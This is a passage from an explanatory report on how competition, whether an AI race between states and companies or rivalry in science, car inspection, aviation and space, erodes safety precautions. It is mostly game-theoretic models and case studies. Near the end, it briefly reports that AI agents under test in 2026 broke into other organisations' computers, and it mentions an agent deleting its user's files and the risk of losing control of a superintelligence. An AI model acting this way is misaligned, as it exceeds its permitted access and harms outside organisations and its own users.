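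Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless is hard to imagine. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could cause similar alarm. A race could also lead to war less directly, by increasing tension over Taiwan and its chip factories or by giving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

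Katzke and Futerman point out that AI able to defeat every foreign army could also help the few people who controlled it overthrow their own government. Americans who want to beat China to protect democracy would have to trust whoever ended up controlling the winning system.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that wanted America to spend more on AI. He later described a different way to protect the country in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to build superintelligence, for fear that its rivals would disable the project, secretly if possible, by open cyberattack if necessary, and with missiles as a last resort.

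They deny calling for attacks. They say such a standoff may soon exist anyway because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and they want to make it stable so that the danger of preventive attack discourages a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections:

- **Progress would continue elsewhere.** Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state train dangerous AI without a huge data centre, so there would be less to attack. Deterrence would buy time, not a permanent halt.
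- **Cyberattacks may not be enough.** Even in wartime, states have rarely used them to do severe damage to a chosen target. If AI projects become well defended, only missiles will remain.
- **States could make mistakes.** A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there.
- **Everyone has to believe in it.** A state that doesn't expect an attack, or doesn't understand why its rivals are afraid, won't hold back.

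Recent AI models that can hack could help with both sabotage and defence, so it's still unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence may be worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead seems close. They can't tell whether deterrence would bring a higher risk of nuclear war than racing would. It's risky to rely for long on a threat that works only if nobody misreads a warning sign, but such a threat might give governments time to negotiate.

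### Whether a state can check on its rival

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might build superintelligence even though it fears extinction. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which the United States considers equally bad. The United States will then build, because the risk is lower. An agreement that reduced the 20 percent risk to below 10 percent would reverse the choice, but the agreement would require some way to check what China is doing.

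They think imperfect checks would be enough. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They argue that states need less confidence in each other as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing widens.

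But the required confidence also depends on how tempting it is to race alone. In the invented example, when *p* is 0.41, mutual restraint is worth 6 and mutual racing only about 2.4. Racing alone, however, is worth 5.9, almost as much as mutual restraint, so a state would need to be about 92 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If *p* were 0.6, it would need to be only about 29 percent sure. Governments that think racing is very dangerous can therefore accept rough inspections, while those that think it is just dangerous enough to avoid would need nearly perfect ones.

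Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word without exposing other military secrets. This is very difficult for AI in general, because military and civilian systems look alike and armed forces use AI for many jobs. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control would be easier for superintelligence, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and nothing would yet depend on it.

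That distinction is less clear in practice. Companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence use the same kind of training to make products for ordinary customers, so an inspector who found a huge data centre might not be able to tell what its next model was for. A treaty could instead limit the size of all training runs, but this would also restrict commercial AI, which would give companies much more reason to oppose it.

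Rendall and colleagues therefore suggest that sharing safety research may be easier than enforcing limits. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about preventing this, even without a treaty. But a method for making AI do what its owner wants could also make it a more reliable weapon.

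## How rivalry lowers precaution in formal models and games

A developer that races can still choose how careful to be, but the payoff examples for states treat racing as a yes-or-no choice with a set chance of catastrophe. Another month of testing makes a model safer but lets a rival get ahead, so the danger depends on how much precaution each developer gives up when it knows others face the same choice. Much of the formal work on this question builds on a short 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

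### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*. Each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precaution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution. The team with the highest score wins.

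Only the winner's precaution affects what happens next. The AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The winner gets 1 if the AI works safely, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster.

A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is the loss it feels from the rival's win. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, while at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

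The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, and the equilibrium is the level of precaution at which none of them would gain by being slightly less careful than the others:

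1. A team that cuts its precaution by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*m*.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The difference is *es*, so the cut gains the team *des*/*m*.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. This costs it *d*/*n*.
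4. The gain equals the cost when *es*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *m*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

If *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a precaution of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance is 80 percent. Extra rivals don't change what a team gains from a small cut in precaution, but they make the team less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster its win could cause. Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the risk with two teams but still leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster with five.

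These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on setting *m* to 1. That setting assumes the weakest possible team could draw level with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest kept all of its own. Nobody knows whether safety work on real AI slows development that much. If *m* were 5, even five teams with maximum enmity would take full precautions.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

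Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| *m* | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
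| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own strength. A team that knows it is weak takes less precaution than one that doesn't know its strength, because only the second has to consider that it might have won without cutting corners.

When every capability is public, the danger comes from a close runner-up. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's. If the leader took full precautions, the rival could win by choosing a precaution just below 0.7, and would prefer that to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its precaution to 0.3. Overtaking it is then no longer worthwhile, because the rival would have to take no precautions just to draw level. The leader still wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

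In the last two rows, public knowledge does more harm than private knowledge. If teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner has to be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everything is public, a strong leader can be reckless because another strong team is just behind. When enmity is lower, private knowledge can do more harm, as in the second row.

Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an arms control agreement also learn how advanced the rival is, which could make a close race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge.

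### When the best team can lose

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version with two states. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of precaution improves a state's chance of winning more.

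Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information makes a disaster more likely than private information does only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In less decisive races, it makes a disaster less likely. In the example they plot, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two when giving up a tenth of full precaution would raise an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent.

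They also let the loser's precaution affect the risk, which is more realistic for AI, since many developers test and release dangerous systems during the race. This makes each state less careful, because its precaution slows it down as much as before but now provides only part of the safety. When enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each takes only half as much precaution if both states' precautions count equally as it does if only the winner's counts.

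Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. The United States learned from *Sputnik* in October 1957 that it was narrowly behind in space, and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and avoided provoking a race. These examples show that governments hurry when they see a rival just ahead, but they provide little evidence about precaution. The Manhattan Project is more relevant, because its physicists tested the first atomic bomb while some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so a race with Germany can't explain why the physicists went ahead.

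### Safety advances that invite more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that choose when to deploy a technology as well as how carefully. Both gradually learn how to use it. At any point, each state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both.

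Research that makes the most powerful version safer can increase the overall risk. Suppose that version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, so a state chooses a weaker one with a 5 percent chance. If researchers reduce the 25 percent to 15, the state may decide that the powerful version is now worth the risk, which raises the chance of a disaster from 5 percent to 15. Economists call this risk compensation. But if states were going to deploy the powerful version anyway, as they often would when enmity is high, the research makes everyone safer. Sharing safety research with a rival therefore helps most clearly when the rival is already taking the risk that the research reduces.

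In *Racing to the Precipice* the danger is greatest when two teams are level, but Stafford and colleagues find that a state somewhat behind a bitter enemy can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. The state that is behind can still win by rushing to deploy a technology it barely understands, whereas an equal has a better chance of winning with a safer version. A state waits if it is too far behind to have much chance or doesn't much mind losing.

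### When rules help and when danger deters

*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, considers whether safety rules could do more harm than good, which *Racing to the Precipice* does not. Companies in this model need a certain number of rounds to dominate some field of AI. Those that follow safety procedures pay for them and move more slowly, while those that don't may suffer a setback. Companies tend to copy whoever is doing better.

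If dominance is only a few rounds away, speed decides the race, and companies that ignore safety tend to take over. But rules improve the outcome only when the risk is in a middle range. If the risk is very high, companies have enough reason to be careful without rules, and if it is very low, the benefits of getting the technology sooner outweigh the occasional setback. When dominance is many rounds away, companies can even be too careful, and society would gain if they took more risks. A regulator would therefore need to know both the level of risk and how close companies are to dominance, two of the most disputed questions in AI.

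Although recent models disagree about whether a big enough danger would stop a race, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel and colleagues, finds that it would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar result. In this model, two companies choose how fast to advance, and they can race forever only if the risk of disaster is low. Keeping to a slower pace is harder if they can hide their capabilities.

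*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. Which conclusion holds depends on whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If a rival would deploy the same dangerous system a month later anyway, a catastrophe ten times worse gives a player no more reason to hold back.

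### A race between paid volunteers

These models assume that people work out what is best for them and do it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The researchers recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, participants chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

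The company in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or 50 if the two tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of a setback rose with the number of times it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

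They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice. For a participant who had just played Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives people to take risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

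Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The rules also rewarded a little recklessness heavily. Against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds won the whole prize instead of half, and the risk of a setback was at most 10 percent even in the most dangerous group. Participants who chose Unsafe may have done so because they understood these incentives. A setback also hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas in most of the models a disaster hurts everyone.

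*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models play the same game more extremely than people do, which is a reason not to substitute them for human participants.

### Intelligence Rising

Role-play games give players far more freedom. In Intelligence Rising, players form four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, and compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Each turn, the teams decide what to research and take other actions, such as making treaties or stealing secrets, and they can hide some of their moves.

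*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though games at conferences had up to 60. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university classes. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. In at least ten, most of the players already worked in those fields.

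Several outcomes kept recurring:

- **Racing:** companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves.
- **Sabotage:** in quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- **Broken agreements:** only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team secretly broke it.
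- **No delays:** no team ever postponed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

The last result is striking because many of the players knew the arguments about AI risk well. But when a game is about to end, players who wait lose, and an unsafe AI harms no real person. A dice roll usually decided whether the AI was safe. Players who would never take such a gamble in real life may take it in a game to find out how the story ends.

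The design also made races likely. The three facilitators, who had helped create the game, designed it so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator would ask each one privately whether it wanted to cheat, which probably gave some players the idea. The facilitators also judged the results of players' actions and later wrote the paper from their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these biases.

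The games also had no comparison group of similar players without rivals, so they can't measure how much competition reduces precaution. They are better at revealing moves that a formal model leaves out, such as sabotage by the side that is behind. They also cast some doubt on the assumption of a single winner, because several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn.

### What the result depends on

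The result in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on three main assumptions: that precaution slows a team down, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a disaster harms everyone equally. Changing any of them can make the race much safer.

If precaution slowed teams only half as much, they would take twice as much of it under the same derivation, and the two teams with a 50 percent chance of disaster would become completely safe. Some precaution may make a team faster. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion *ai arms race* suggested that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to be effective at all. An AI agent that deletes its user's files is both dangerous and useless, so its developer has to fix the problem to win many customers. But the need to win customers gives a developer no reason to fix a fault that appears only after the sale.

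The assumption about winning affects the model through enmity between teams. If the loser still did well, for example by selling a slightly worse product or receiving part of the winner's profits, teams would have less reason to cut corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the model alongside one such proposal, in which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits.

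Liability changes the third assumption by making a disaster worse for the team that causes it. Armstrong and colleagues leave liability out, but it is easy to add. Suppose the responsible team also pays damages *L*, measured on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. If no team knows any capability, equilibrium precaution becomes

*s* = (*L* + (1 + *L*)*m*/*n*)/(*e* + *L*), again up to a maximum of 1.

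When *m* and *e* are both 1 and damages equal the prize, two teams take full precautions. With five teams, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 30 percent, and damages of four times the prize would reduce it to zero. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Liability is therefore most useful for accidents that a company would survive, though precautions against those may also prevent some larger disasters.

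Customers can reward precaution too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, which build products on it. Competition generally makes those businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer product attracts customers from rivals. The supplier may invest too little, because much of the benefit of its safety work goes to others. Tsoy considers harms including toxic output, misinformation and malicious use. A business can notice when a chatbot insults its customers, but it can't easily tell whether the developer skimped on precautions against loss of control.

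## What competition did to safety in other fields

Formal models and games suggest that competition leads rivals to take fewer precautions. In other fields, researchers have measured this effect by comparing work done under strong competition with similar work done under weak competition. These studies look at the quality of protein models and at exhaust emissions, where mistakes are rarely catastrophic, but they isolate the effect of competition better than any single disaster can.

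### Racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at crystals. The team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how far along their rivals are. They upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, which scores each one on objective measures such as how well the model fits the X-ray data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 of these structures, each the first of its kind, to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect rivals.

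Hill and Stein couldn't observe what each team expected, so they used the importance of the project instead. They measured importance by predicted citations, which they estimated from facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They counted a race whenever a second team had already submitted the same protein by the time the first team's version came out. Projects at the 90th percentile of importance were over 60 percent more likely to end in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the more important projects about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

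Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why scientists did worse work on important proteins. Adjusting for protein size barely changed the result, and the same scientist tended to do worse work on her more important projects. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and who publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as steeply as importance rose, but it fell much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate made scientists finish important projects more than four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

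The comparison is imperfect because the structural genomics groups mostly worked on smaller and less studied proteins, and they may have cared somewhat about being first. So Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower. Either scientists don't like to admit that they would skip checks, or they save most of that time in other ways.

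Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost these races got less attention but were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but the protein data suggest that even a much smaller prize for coming first can lower quality.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by repeating the work. This was expensive because they usually had to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein put the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The quality could be recovered only because a bad protein model doesn't destroy anything.

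### Passing dirty cars

Sometimes customers want a company to be careless. A driver who takes a car for an emissions test wants it to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't attract drivers by charging less. They had reason to be lenient because drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer could bring in thousands of dollars of repairs.

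Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. That is tiny, but only 7 percent of cars failed, so it means that about one in every hundred failing cars passed instead. Two further comparisons suggest cheating was the reason:

- **Stations without customers to lose:** 442 stations tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby.
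- **Cars that were harder to cheat on:** mechanics could hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, and a stricter rule made this harder for cars built from 2001 onwards. Competition raised the pass rate for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.

New stations, which needed customers most, responded more strongly to nearby competitors than established ones did. But owners choose where to open stations, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain competition caused the difference.

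In Chile the government decides when a new car inspection company may enter a local market, which makes the effect of competition easier to identify. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor arrived, the chance that a car passed at an existing company rose by almost 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so companies rejected about half as many cars. The increase began about six months before the new station opened, apparently because existing companies wanted a reputation for leniency by the time drivers had a choice.

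Most of the harm came with the first competitor, and further ones made little difference, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* every extra team adds to the danger. Barahona and colleagues think the small effect of further competitors explains the small effect found in New York, where most stations already had plenty of competition even if the nearest rival was more than two blocks away. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, they also found almost no effect. A study of an already crowded market can therefore badly underestimate the effect of competition.

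The Chilean inspections also covered brakes and other safety equipment, and companies became more lenient on those too. Air pollution rose by about 20 percent after a competitor arrived, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents. Drivers have good reason to fix bad brakes even if the car has passed, but they gain almost nothing from fixing a dirty exhaust. Neither result is conclusive. Chile usually added stations where the number of cars was growing, and more cars also cause more pollution. Accidents have so many causes that a small increase would be hard to detect.

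### Airlines short of money

Competition can also reduce safety indirectly, by leaving companies with less money for maintenance and training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the finances of 35 large American airlines with their accidents and less serious incidents from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of both, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones.

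This is weaker evidence about competition than the other studies provide. An airline can lose money because of a recession, high fuel prices or bad managers, and bad managers might also cause accidents directly. Fatal crashes were rare even then, so a few could change the results for a small airline. Data for the whole American industry show no link between its profits and its accident rate, so the danger seems to come more from particular companies in financial trouble than from bad years for the industry.

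### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

No one can know how many people would have died in the American and Soviet space programs if the two countries had not been competing. Official inquiries can show what went wrong and sometimes whether a deadline was to blame, but governments choose who conducts them and what to publish.

On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA was trying to reach the moon before 1970 and before the Soviet Union. Its review board never established what started the fire, but thought an electrical arc was most likely. The board blamed the deaths on conditions including a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen, large amounts of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and a hatch that the crew couldn't open quickly. NASA hadn't classified the test as hazardous,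 because the rocket contained no fuel.

The board did not list schedule pressure as a cause, though its report contains signs of haste. The manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. Staff received more than 200 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the test, which left them too little time to learn the procedure, but the board concluded that this hadn't contributed to the accident. Complacency explains at least as much as haste does, since NASA had flown every earlier crew in pure oxygen without a fire.

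Less than three months later, on 24 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. All three earlier attempts to fly the new spacecraft without a crew had gone badly. One went out of control in orbit, one ended in an explosion on the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole burned through its heat shield. Soviet investigators found that the small parachute hadn't pulled hard enough to drag the main one out of its container, and the reserve then failed to open properly.

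The Soviet government never published a full report. The evidence of political pressure to launch comes mostly from the diaries and memoirs of people in the programme, some of whom had reasons to blame others. Still, the decision to put a man on board after three failures is hard to explain unless the programme was rushed. A second spacecraft, due to meet Komarov's in orbit, had the same parachute defect, and its crew survived because controllers cancelled its launch over problems with the first flight.

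Secrecy also made the race more dangerous. In 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986. NASA might have taken the danger of oxygen more seriously if it had known, but it had also heard of several such fires in American chambers and kept its design.

The United States and the Soviet Union both became more careful after publicly known deaths in their space programs, even though the race was still on. NASA waited 21 months before flying astronauts again, and used the time to redesign the hatch, remove flammable material and add nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. The Soviets waited 18 months and flew several more Soyuz craft without crews. Rivalry may still have kept both governments from delaying flights before those deaths.

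### Windscale

The reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British bombs. By 1957 Britain also wanted to build a hydrogen bomb and test it before an international test ban made that impossible. To supply the programme, engineers made tritium, a bomb ingredient, by loading one of the reactors with lithium cartridges, which its designers hadn't planned for.

The reactor's core was made of graphite, which stores energy as radiation damages it. Operators periodically had to heat the core to release this energy. On 8 October 1957 they thought the release was dying out, so they heated the core a second time. Two days later they found fuel on fire. They put the fire out with water on 11 October, but it had already spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles.

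Sir William Penney, who directed Britain's bomb design, led the official inquiry. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly. It also blamed instruments that didn't measure the hottest parts of the core, the lack of a proper operating manual, and unclear responsibilities within the organisation. Later histories, above all Lorna Arnold's, emphasise schedule pressure more and describe a small staff with too many urgent tasks. That pressure can explain the unplanned cartridges and the overstretched staff better than it explains the badly placed instruments, which dated from the original design.

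Despite the hurry to build Windscale, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters at the top of the reactors' tall chimneys after construction had begun. Colleagues mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies", but the filters caught much of the radioactive dust from the fire.

Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary of Penney's findings because he feared the full report would harm his attempt to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. The full report stayed secret until 1988. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb four weeks after the fire.

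### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best documentary evidence that a rival's progress affected safety decisions comes from commercial aviation. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to place a huge order with Airbus. In 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737, a 1960s design, and called the result the 737 MAX.

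The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for eighteen months. Its September 2020 report found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, which led it to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Several decisions fit this finding:

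- Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the new one. This gave it a reason to play down MCAS, and it left the system out of the pilots' manual.
- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the regulator.
- Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

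The committee also blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, its concealment of information, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members didn't endorse it. Indonesian investigators found other causes of the Lion Air crash, including a miscalibrated sensor from a Florida repair shop.

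Competition can't be a complete explanation, because Airbus competed in the same market and produced an aircraft without this fault. But Airbus had moved first, and Boeing was trying to catch up using an older design that left less room for large engines. The new stations in New York and the small airlines in Rose's data were also in weak positions, which suggests looking for danger among the competitors with the most to lose.

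### Why airlines got safer anyway

Boeing and Airbus have competed fiercely for decades, and so have the airlines that buy from them, yet flying has become far safer. MIT aviation risk researcher Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

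The deregulation of US airlines is a rough test of whether more competition reverses this trend. Until 1978 the government controlled which routes airlines flew and what they charged, so they competed on service instead of price. In another paper, Rose describes the fear after deregulation that lower fares would lead airlines to spend less on safety, which passengers can't see.

Airline crashes did not increase after deregulation in 1978. According to a 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 afterwards, and passenger deaths fell from 168 to 122, although people were flying more. Its author and the economist William Shughart had earlier looked for any harm in the death rates of major airlines from 1964 to 1986 and found none. Accident rates were already falling before 1978 as jets and navigation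 improved, so these figures show that competition didn't cancel the improvement, but not that it made flying safer.

Congress had deregulated fares and routes and left the safety rules alone. Several other conditions also helped:

- **Visible accidents:** nobody can hide the crash of an airliner, and passengers avoid airlines that crash. The pilots are on board too.
- **Liability:** airlines and manufacturers have to compensate victims' families, and their insurers take an interest in how they operate.
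- **A common regulator:** the FAA sets minimum standards for every American airline, so none can undercut the others by skipping required maintenance without breaking the law.
- **Shared incident data:** independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, so an airline can learn from a near miss at a competitor.

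These conditions reinforce one another, so we can't tell from the American record how much each contributed. All four were present for the 737 MAX, and they still failed because the regulator relied on Boeing for information that Boeing withheld. Liability didn't prevent the crashes, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, because a penalty deters managers only if they expect an accident.

### Signs of danger

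The studies and accidents suggest that rivalry tends to make work less safe under several conditions, most of which outsiders can see before anything goes wrong.

| Condition | Evidence | Can outsiders see it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on people who aren't customers | In Chile, pollution rose after competitors arrived, but accidents didn't measurably | Usually |
| Carelessness is hard to detect | In New York, competition mattered for cars that were easy to cheat on | Partly, through surprise inspections |
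| Coming second is costly | Scientists who imagined a rival planned to finish six months sooner | Yes, from contracts, prizes and market shares |
| A competitor is new, behind or short of money | New test stations, small airlines, Boeing in 2011 | Yes, if it publishes accounts |
| Rivals hide accidents from one another | The Soviet oxygen fire of 1961 | Yes, from the reporting rules, though not the accidents |
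| Staff feel pressure to approve unsafe work | Boeing during the 737 MAX programme | Only with access to the organisation |

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength. The comparison of older and newer cars is the most convincing, since the same stations tested both and only the difficulty of cheating changed sharply. The claim about hidden accidents rests mainly on a few cases. Being able to detect bad work doesn't always prevent it. For example, protein scientists rushed even though the archive published their quality scores.

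Pressure on staff is the most direct warning sign, and an organisation can measure it. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and 39 percent of those who replied reported undue pressure. The first 737 MAX crash happened almost two years later, and the public learned of the survey only after the second crash.

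## What competition has done to safety in AI

AI companies don't publish staff surveys like Boeing's, so outsiders rely on other evidence. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now mention rivals in their written safety rules. Journalists have reported that companies shortened their tests. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. Each is evidence of something different, because a company can weaken a promise and still test more than before, or test for months and still have an accident.

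### Safety rules that mention rivals

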